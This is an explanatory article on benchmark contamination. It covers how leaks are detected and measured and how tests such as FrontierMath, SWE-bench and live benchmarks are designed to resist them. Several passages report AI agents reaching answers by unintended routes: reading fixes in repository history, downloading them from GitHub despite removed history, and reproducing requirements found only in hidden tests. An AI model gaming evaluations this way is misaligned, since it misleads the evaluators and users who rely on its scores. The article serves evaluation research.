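Each percentage is the share of a test that the model wrote out. Baidu's ERNIE has the highest average of the four models before the correction and the lowest after it.

The corrected average isn't an estimate of what ERNIE can do, because the model might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, the correction lowers its score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the highest possible corrected score was 19.9%, because only that share of the questions could still earn points. ERNIE got about 86% of those questions right, compared with about 92% of the questions it had recited. It may be good at school maths, or it may have trained on the remaining questions too without reciting them, and the test can't show which.

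Low figures are weak evidence as well. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but has more tests and its own reference solutions. A model that has memorised the HumanEval version therefore scores close to zero for leakage on HumanEval+, because its solution doesn't match the new one word for word. Some apparent leaks are also false alarms. All four models seemed to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model that sees one can produce the other without having memorised it.

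### Measuring how expected the text is

Memorised text should surprise a model less than new text does. The standard measure is the loss, which for a text of *n* words is:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(word *t*, given the words before it)

This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure that early detectors of AI writing used. In a contamination test, a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. Calculating the loss requires the probability the model assigns to each word. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with downloadable weights, but usually not from a commercial one.

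Ordinary sentences also have a low loss, so they can be mistaken for text the model has seen. The Min-K% method therefore averages only the least probable words, such as names and numbers, which a model would be unlikely to predict unless it had seen them. Other methods subtract the loss of a second model, because easy text should be easy for both. They need a comparable model that hasn't seen the test, which can be hard to find.

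Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves, so they knew what the detectors should find. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Someone checking for contamination has the benchmark's questions and answers but not the chains of steps the model trained on, so the detectors had to use eight responses that the model generated for each question.

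The researchers introduced contamination at two points. At the earlier one, they taught an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason by training it on worked solutions. The contaminated version's training material included half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. It scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% for a version trained only on clean material. The model then went through reinforcement learning, a common next stage in which it attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. The problems at this stage were clean.

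For the later point, four models that could already reason were trained on the leaked halves as the last step. Their average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points.

The table gives each detector's AUC for distinguishing leaked questions from unseen ones in the same benchmark. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows the average across the four models.

| Detector | What it examines | Early contamination, before reinforcement learning | Early contamination, after it | Contamination as the last step |
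|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability compared with a reference model's | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss | Average improbability of the words | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Min-K% | The least probable words | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Max-K% | The most probable words | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Ref | Difference from another model's loss | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| CDD | How similar repeated answers are | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
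| Verbatim | Completing a hidden part | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Zlib | Loss compared with how compressible the text is | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Neighbor | Loss compared with slightly altered text | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Min-K%++ | A refined version of Min-K% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Half of the detectors hardly worked at the start. The other five all got worse after reinforcement learning, and kept getting worse as it continued. The leaked questions still raised the model's score, which was 45.5%, compared with 40.5% for a model that went through the same two stages of training without them. The detectors got worse because of a component that many reinforcement learning methods share, so a developer could erase the evidence of contamination without meaning to or knowing it was there.

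When contamination came last, the detectors failed for a different reason. They all rely on a difference between the leaked and unseen halves of each benchmark, and little difference remained because the models had become more confident about both halves by a similar amount.

These were fairly small models, and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so the individual results are noisy. A tester also doesn't usually need to know which questions leaked. An AUC of 0.60 is useless for judging one question, but with 300 leaked questions and 300 unseen ones its standard error would be about 0.024, so the difference between the two groups would be unmistakable. But when a whole benchmark has leaked, it has no unseen questions for comparison, so somebody has to write them.

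### Writing a twin of the test

If a model does much better on a public test than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, it probably owes part of its score to the public questions. This comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works on any model, and it also detects benchmaxxing.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made such a twin for GSM8K, called GSM1k. They had people write 2,108 problems without AI. They dropped those where a second person got a different answer and some that failed a final check, then chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. To check the match, they paid people to pick out the new problem when it was shown with four from GSM8K. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.1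 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 of the new ones, so the twin was no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The often quoted figure of 13% comes from the first version of the paper. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more. But the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

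A model can therefore have seen the test problems in training and still be able to solve new ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for just one model. Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. A small drop then shows that the score is roughly right, but not that the training data was clean.

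A twin test can't reveal small effects. For a model that gets about 90% of questions right, the margin of error on the difference between its scores on two tests of this size is a little over 2 percentage points, which may be more than the gap between two competing models.

Newer comparisons have found larger drops, though on harder tasks. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Lo and Lo, slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are harder to interpret than GSM1k's because the changes may have made some tasks more difficult, and the study reports no check with human programmers like the one for GSM1k. With 89 tasks, the margin of error is also much wider.

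### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model has to write a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

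OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentions, and so rejected fixes that worked. If a model could pass the faulty tasks only with inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

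The other reason is that models had the inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a note that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

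OpenAI then looked for more evidence by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote out a task's details and fix from only the task's number. GPT-5 knew the correct fixes and could have given them away by accident, so a separate AI judge checked the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

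This is very good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so nobody can use this evidence to correct old scores. It also doesn't show that anyone trained on the benchmark itself, because the fixes are part of popular open-source projects, which AI developers have good reasons to train on. Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not have removed those fixes.

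### Answers found on the web

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web over many steps before they answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one of them, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical and science questions. They distinguished three levels of contamination: the search results may list pages likely to hold the benchmark, the agent may open a page containing the question, or it may open a page with both the question and the answer. They used another AI model to detect the third level by reading the pages. On one benchmark where people had also labelled the cases, this model found 83% of them with no false alarms.

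| Benchmark | Questions | Agent opened a page with the answer | Score on questions with no suspicious search results | Score on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 149 | 2.0% | 20.8% | 24.8% |
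| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 37.6% | 40.6% |

The study concludes that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to be the difference between the last two columns for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. But the detector found that the agent had seen the answers to only three of the 149 questions there, which can add at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, where the agent found by far the most answers, the same subtraction gives a negative number. The questions that led to suspicious search results were probably easier or harder than the others to begin with, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the leaks.

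A better guide for MedMCQA is how the agent's accuracy varied with what it had seen. It got about 98% of questions right where it had opened a page with the answer but not one that merely repeated the question, 84% where it had seen only suspicious links, and 90% where it had seen none. If it would otherwise have scored 84% to 90% on the leaked questions, the leaks added 2 to 3 points to its total score.

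The amount of leakage also depends on the agent, so the same benchmark can be nearly clean for one and badly contaminated for another. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for fewer than 3 in 100.

Anthropic reported a much smaller problem with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In a correction to its 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said an improved check had flagged 11 answers from a team of agents as reached in unintended ways. It blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those questions again. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 multi-agent answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only five were still correct on a second run, and the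 score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

A tester can remove the leak and give the model the same question again, because a model, unlike a student who has seen the answer, usually keeps no memory of its first attempt. Comparing the two results measures how much the leak helped, whereas comparing scores on different groups of questions only suggests it.

### Fixes left in the repository

Programmers store code in repositories that keep every version of it. A careless benchmark maker who copies a project as it was before a bug fix may also copy the later versions, which contain the fix. An AI agent can then read the answer with a standard command. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), this happened in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

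*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured how much leaked information raised scores on the multilingual version of SWE-bench. That benchmark removed later versions of the code from Python projects but not from projects in other languages, and some task descriptions contained the number of the change that had fixed the bug. The study removed the later versions and retested eight models on the same 300 tasks. None scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Because the leak helped some models much more than others, a leaderboard can't be corrected by adjusting every score by the same amount.

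Deleting the history doesn't help if the agent can download it again. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of programming tasks used to train a model. Although the developers had removed the later versions, the agent fetched the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. In another set of tasks, 11 of the 19 perfect scores involved such downloads. The developers responded by restricting which websites the agent could reach.

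*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, found that agents could cheat on all four agent benchmarks it used by looking in the repository's history or searching the web. Poolside fixed the history leaks and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' makers. It also checked its own runs with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

### What transcripts can and can't show

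People found most of these cases by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote, which commands it ran and what those commands returned. A transcript can show that a model opened the answer. People can't read every transcript, since a single task can run to hundreds of millions of words and word fragments, so testers increasingly use other AI models to read them.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built such scanners for four kinds of flaw, including access to the answer, and compared their results with human judgments. The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person checking a random sample would probably have missed. The scanners also missed some cases, and their accuracy varied a lot with the benchmark and the model doing the scanning.

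Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many transcripts somebody has to read before finding nothing is reassuring. If a share *v* of transcripts contains a violation and the reader notices a share *s* of the violations, the probability of finding none in *n* transcripts is:

(1 − *v* × *s*)^*n*

A person who notices 80% of violations has to read about 75 transcripts to rule out a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence, and a scanner that detects half of them has to process about 120. But in the BrowseComp run with Opus 4.6, only 0.9% of answers were flagged. The same person would have to read about 430 transcripts to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of those.

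A memorised answer may leave no trace in a transcript, because the model can write it down as if it had worked it out. Sometimes the reasoning reveals the memorisation, as with GPT-5.2 and the missing parameter. Schaeffer and Räuker found a more systematic case in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests showed up in 23% of Kimi K3.1's attempts and in none of its predecessor's. Kimi K3.1 kept following one of these requirements even after Schaeffer and Räuker changed the task to contradict it.

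*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this with a different setup and found such statements in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older model. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't specify vocal ranges, but when asked to list its instructions, Kimi included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A model might guess some of these because singers' ranges are fairly conventional, but it would be much harder to guess the instruction to keep following a rule that the task now contradicts.

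### What detection is still good for

One advantage of detecting contamination over detecting AI help in essays is that mistakes do less harm. A false flag on an essay can get an honest student punished. If a tester wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 benchmark questions, they can leave those questions out without accusing anyone, and the score will hardly change unless the flagged questions were unusually easy or hard.

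Developers can therefore run sensitive checks on their own data and transcripts and remove anything doubtful. Outside auditors can find leaks for others to close, as with the repository histories. Readers of old results can adjust a score for a leak if someone has measured the same model with and without it. Otherwise, they should treat small gaps between models on a leaky benchmark as uninformative.

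A clean result justifies much less confidence. When OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, its checks had found only rare and milder signs of contamination, and no model could recite a complete fix. Those checks looked for memorised answers, so they couldn't reveal that some copies of the benchmark had the fixes in their files. They also weren't designed to find faulty tasks, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

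## Which evaluation designs resist contamination?

A tester who can't prove that a model hasn't seen a test can try to design the test so that the model couldn't have seen it. The tester can keep the questions secret, write them after the model's training has ended, generate new versions with a program, publish them in a form that is useless for training, or ask questions that nobody has answered yet. These methods fail if the model can find the answers during the test, so testers also have to control what it can access.

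### Secret questions

In a held-out test, the tester keeps the questions and answers private and publishes only the scores. The questions aren't on the web, so they don't end up in training data by accident. How well this works depends on who holds the questions and who receives them when the test runs.

FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, shows how complicated this can get. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest ones, in a group called Tier 4, can take days. OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had by the time of that test:

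| | Private problems | Problems OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI is the only developer that has any FrontierMath problems. In a comment on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems it has. This protection relies only on a rule, and even a developer that follows the rule could use the problems to choose between versions of a model.

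Because OpenAI doesn't have all the solutions, its models can be checked for contamination by comparing their scores on the problems it has solutions for with their scores on the rest. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce. Neither difference was statistically significant. The check could miss a sizeable advantage, because with only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points.

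Running a test can also expose it, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the developer's servers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) describes an alternative in which a trusted third party or a secure computing environment brings the model and the questions together. But developers of commercial models are often unwilling to hand over their weights, and the extra cost and delay are hardest on open-source developers.

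Scores leak information too, even if nobody sees a question. Suppose a private test has *n* yes-or-no questions, and a leaderboard reports the exact score of every submission. An entrant who knows nothing submits *k* sets of random answers. Whenever a set scores below 50%, the entrant reverses all its answers, so every set is now slightly better than chance. The entrant then takes a majority vote among the sets on each question. The expected score is about:

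Φ(0.8 × √(*k*/*n*))

where Φ is again the fraction of a normal distribution below a given point. On a test with 500 questions, 100 submissions are enough to reach 64%, and 500 submissions reach 79%. Few developers would do this deliberately, but a developer who tries dozens of versions of a model on the same private test and keeps the best one benefits from the same effect on a smaller scale. The tester can limit the number of submissions, round the scores, or keep a second set of questions for a single final run.

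Secrecy also means fewer people can find mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Problems this difficult would be hard to check even if they were public, but outsiders might have found some of the errors sooner.

Even perfect secrecy doesn't keep a test from becoming too easy for models. When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems left after the revision. It solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

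OpenAI's access to solutions can't explain that score. Epoch AI had held back 20 Tier 4 problems, and the revision removed only seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 of the 20 were still in use. A model that missed one problem out of 41 must have solved at least 12 of those. The held-back problems were enough to show that the improvement was real, but the test could no longer rank the best models.

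Other tests become saturated just as quickly, meaning that the top models' scores bunch together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old, but it was already 42.9% among those less than two years old.

### Questions newer than the model

A live benchmark keeps replacing its questions, so it doesn't need to keep them secret for long. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources such as maths competitions, research papers and news articles, and uses only questions with an objectively correct answer. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so a tester can limit a model's score to problems published after its training data ends.

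A live benchmark's questions protect against contamination only while they are newer than the model. For example, the sixth release of LiveCodeBench contains problems published up to April 2025. A model trained in 2026 could have seen all of them, so its score on that release is no more trustworthy than its score on an ordinary public test. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore describe LiveBench as "contamination-limited" rather than free of contamination. Before relying on a live benchmark, a reader should compare the date of its newest questions with the model's release date.

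Developers also use this method internally. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can take control of software with known security flaws. Because the model might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from June to August 2026.

New questions can still resemble old ones. Contest organisers reuse ideas, and a model trained on thousands of past problems may recognise the trick in a new one. Most programmers would call this skill, but a good score on fresh contest problems still doesn't show how a model handles an unfamiliar kind of problem.

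The main cost is the constant need for new questions, and small batches give imprecise scores. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 new questions and a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 10 percentage points either way. The margin is larger for the difference between two models' scores when the models answered different questions.

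| New questions | Margin on one score near 50% | Margin on the gap between two models that answered different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |
| 2,500 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

If one model scores 50% on the spring's 100 questions and another scores 60% on the autumn's, nobody can tell whether the second is better, even if both sets are equally hard. Testing both models on the autumn questions reduces the uncertainty without risking contamination, because the older model can't have seen them. If there are 20 questions that only one of the two models gets right, the margin of error on the gap falls from 14 points to about 9. Many published comparisons ignore this kind of error. Ulurmak and Kurban note that only 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates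 or statistical tests.

First Proof combines new questions with secrecy by asking mathematicians for problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. In its third round, in October 2026, five AI systems had 24 hours each to solve ten problems. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymous solutions. Wrong answers lost points, so it was better to leave a problem blank than to answer it wrongly. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine problems and that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, but with so few problems the difference could easily be chance. Running Astra cost $36, so the experts' time was by far the scarcer resource. The organisers publish the problems afterwards, so they need ten new ones for the next round.

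### Generated and altered questions

A program can produce new questions much faster than people can. In the letter-writing problem from the previous section, James writes 3 pages to 2 friends twice a week, which makes 624 pages a year. A program can vary the number of pages (*a*), friends (*b*) and times per week (*c*), and calculate the answer as 52 × *a* × *b* × *c*. If each number can take nine values, there are 729 versions. A model that has only memorised "624" will fail almost all of them.

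A model that has memorised the method will pass all 729 versions. That is fine if the evaluation is meant to measure school arithmetic, since knowing the method is the ability being tested. But changing the numbers doesn't help show whether a model can work out a method for itself.

Large numbers of generated questions can also give a false impression of precision. A benchmark with 5,000 questions made from 50 templates covers only 50 kinds of problem. If a model can solve half of the templates, the estimated share of such problems it can solve has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, however many questions each template generates.

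Deeper alterations block more memorised methods. The program could rewrite the question so that it gives the yearly total and the solver must find how often James writes, or it could add that he takes August off. But such changes may make the question harder, as with MaxxBench's altered programming tasks. Shallow alterations can be too weak. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that models can handle shuffled answer options, synonyms and renamed code because they were trained on text disguised in these ways.

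AI models can also write entirely new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes multiple-choice tests produced this way from textbooks on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a chapter, writes a chain of reasoning steps, and then writes a question whose solution follows those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks the chain, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and sends faulty questions back for repair.

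Human experts spent 118 hours solving samples of the questions. In the random samples, they found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance ones, while other researchers have estimated error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. If the questions leak, the program can generate new ones, but checking 500 of them at the experts' pace of 24 minutes per problem would take 200 hours.

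The two models that wrote and checked the questions were also among the 12 that took the test. Questions that Claude Opus 4.6 misunderstands are less likely to pass its checks, so the remaining questions may favor it. Using different models to write the test would avoid this. The textbooks may well be in every model's training data, so these questions measure how well a model applies published knowledge.

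### Questions that a model can answer but not read

In May 2026 Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed that benchmark makers publish the numbers a model computes internally when it reads a question, instead of the question's text. A model could use these numbers to answer the question, but the researchers argue that it could not be trained on them.

The idea relies on how transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, process text. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to identify relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a cache instead of recomputing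 them for each new token.

For a question with *t* tokens and a model with *L* layers, the benchmark maker would release:

- the cached keys and values of all *t* tokens in all *L* layers
- the last token's internal state just before the final layer
- the correct answer, as ordinary text.

The model uses the last token's state to finish the final layer's calculation, which gives a probability for every possible first word of the answer. It picks one and continues as usual, getting information about the question from the cached keys and values, without using the question's words. Standard training does require the words, because it adjusts the model to make each actual word of the text more probable, and the cache doesn't list the words.

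Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that such a benchmark must have three properties. They rely on other researchers' results and report no experiments of their own.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Recovering the question is too difficult or expensive | Doubtful, because attacks already exist |
| Equivalence | The model answers about as it would from the text | True by design for the model that made the cache; untested for benchmarks converted to another model |
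| Interoperability | Testers can convert the cache for use in other models | Indirect, from experiments that joined parts of different networks |

Attackers have already recovered text from cached values, even compressed ones. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that these attacks work much less well on the attention designs that many newer models use, and that adding noise or scrambling the cache could help. But anyone who can run the model from the cache can more simply add an instruction to repeat the question, and the model can use the cached values to do so. A developer could also keep the cached values fixed and train the model to produce the published answers from them.

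The proposal therefore protects mainly against accidents, such as a web crawler picking up a benchmark along with other pages. This would be useful, since accidents are probably a common cause of contamination. But a password-protected file gives much the same protection, takes almost no effort to set up, and can still be opened by people who want to check it for errors.

Independent testers also couldn't run the benchmark on the commercial models that most people want to compare. Converting the cache for another model requires that model's weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish, and their public interfaces accept text and images but not cached values from outside. The model's developer would have to run the benchmark and could then recover the questions.

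The files are also very large. Uncompressed, the cache for a small model, Llama 2 7B, takes about half a megabyte per token, so a 200-token question needs 100 MB. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to less than 1 MB. The method suits single questions with separate answers better than tasks where an agent acts over many steps and each result affects the next.

### Problems nobody has solved

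Open problems resist contamination because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which solve or make progress on 372 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Contamination in the usual sense can't explain these results, although the model will have learned many of the techniques from published work.

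The results are hard to interpret. The model made progress on roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems OpenAI gave it and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. A success rate on open problems depends heavily on which ones the tester chooses, because specialists have failed for decades to solve some of them, while others have received little attention. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had on the rest.

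Somebody also has to check the answers without an answer key. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean guarantees that the code proves the statement written in it, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the one mathematicians were asking about. Four days after the release, nobody had done this. Specialists have to read the manuscripts that have no Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with a procedure for revising the papers.

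In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to solve both problems in advance. Bloom runs a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 statements from the 652 questions still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Each statement is written in Lean, and a model must prove or disprove it. Every model gets one attempt per statement, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and the results include the failures.

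In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Two successes are too few to estimate Astra's success rate on similar problems, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. But in repeated attempts under various conditions, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four, so the successes weren't flukes. With larger budgets, it also solved three more problems.

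Requiring proofs in Lean makes the grading reliable, but it also tests how well a model can translate its proof into Lean. When an OpenAI model solved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, its written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model could find a correct proof but run out of money before it finished the translation.

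Open problems also become vulnerable to contamination once they are solved. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). None of the models tested so far had training data late enough to include those solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before their training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

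This removes the contamination but biases the comparison against older models. Once the 17 are gone, Astra loses credit for the problems it was the first to solve. A newer model that solves one of the remaining 51 will look better than Astra, even if Astra solved more problems when they were open. The remaining problems are also likely harder, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

Some open problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI has a separate collection of these, each with its own checking program, and sells access to the checkers. This doesn't give away the solutions because nobody has them. But the checkers take a lot of work to write and can be wrong. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems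 have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect model couldn't score 100%.

### A closed environment

Even when evaluators control the questions, a model can still find answers or interfere with the grading during the test. The leaks described in the previous section came through repository histories and downloads from GitHub. FrontierMath Erdős prevents such leaks by splitting every attempt between two containers, which are isolated software environments without network access. The model works in one, where it can run any command. The other holds a clean copy of Lean and the official problem statement, and receives only the model's finished proof.

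Altering the Lean installation in the first container therefore achieves nothing. The checker also rejects proofs of a slightly different statement, proofs that redefine a term to make the problem trivial, and proofs that assume the result. It runs the submitted code in a further restricted area, because Lean files can contain commands that run during checking and might otherwise change the verdict.

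For programming tasks, the tester has to remove more. The fix may be in the project's later history, in a newer version of the software already installed on the machine, or in a download cache, and the task description may mention the number of the change. The hidden tests also belong in the second container, where the model can't read or edit them.

Blocking internet access makes the test less like real work, since programmers and mathematicians routinely look things up. FrontierMath Erdős gives models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The original FrontierMath allows web searches, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* defends this by arguing that the problems aren't public and that consulting papers is legitimate. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much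 of the intended work. Finding the preprint may be good research, but it makes the problem a poor test of what the author meant to measure.

### A worked design for a coding test

Suppose a group of companies wants to know which AI model is best at fixing bugs in unfamiliar software. They want results soon after each model comes out, so they can't wait months for bugs newer than the model to appear. They could keep the questions secret, replace them regularly and run the tests in a closed environment.

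Each quarter, the organisers collect 400 recently fixed bugs from 40 private codebases, ten from each. No public copy of the code or the fixes exists, so the organisers don't have to trust model developers' stated training cutoffs. One engineer writes a description of each bug and a set of hidden tests. A second engineer fixes the bug from the description alone. If that fix works but the tests reject it, the tests are too narrow, which was a common fault in SWE-bench Verified. At five hours per task, the work takes 2,000 hours a quarter, or about four full-time engineers.

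With 400 independent tasks, the margin of error on a score near 50% would be about 5 points. But bugs from the same codebase are alike, so the tasks carry less information than their number suggests. If *m* tasks come from each codebase and the correlation between the results of two such tasks is *ρ*, the effective number of tasks is:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.05, the 400 tasks are equivalent to about 276 independent ones, and the margin rises to about 6 points. Using 80 codebases with five tasks each would be better, but the organisers would have to persuade twice as many owners to share their code.

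The model works in a container with only the files as they were before the fix, without their history, and software packages from the same date. It has offline documentation but no network access. When it finishes, the organisers copy its changes into a second container and run the hidden tests there. Before each round, an engineer spends a day trying to cheat by searching the first container for the fixes and attempting to alter the verdict. The organisers run each version of a model once, with a fixed budget, and read a sample of the transcripts.

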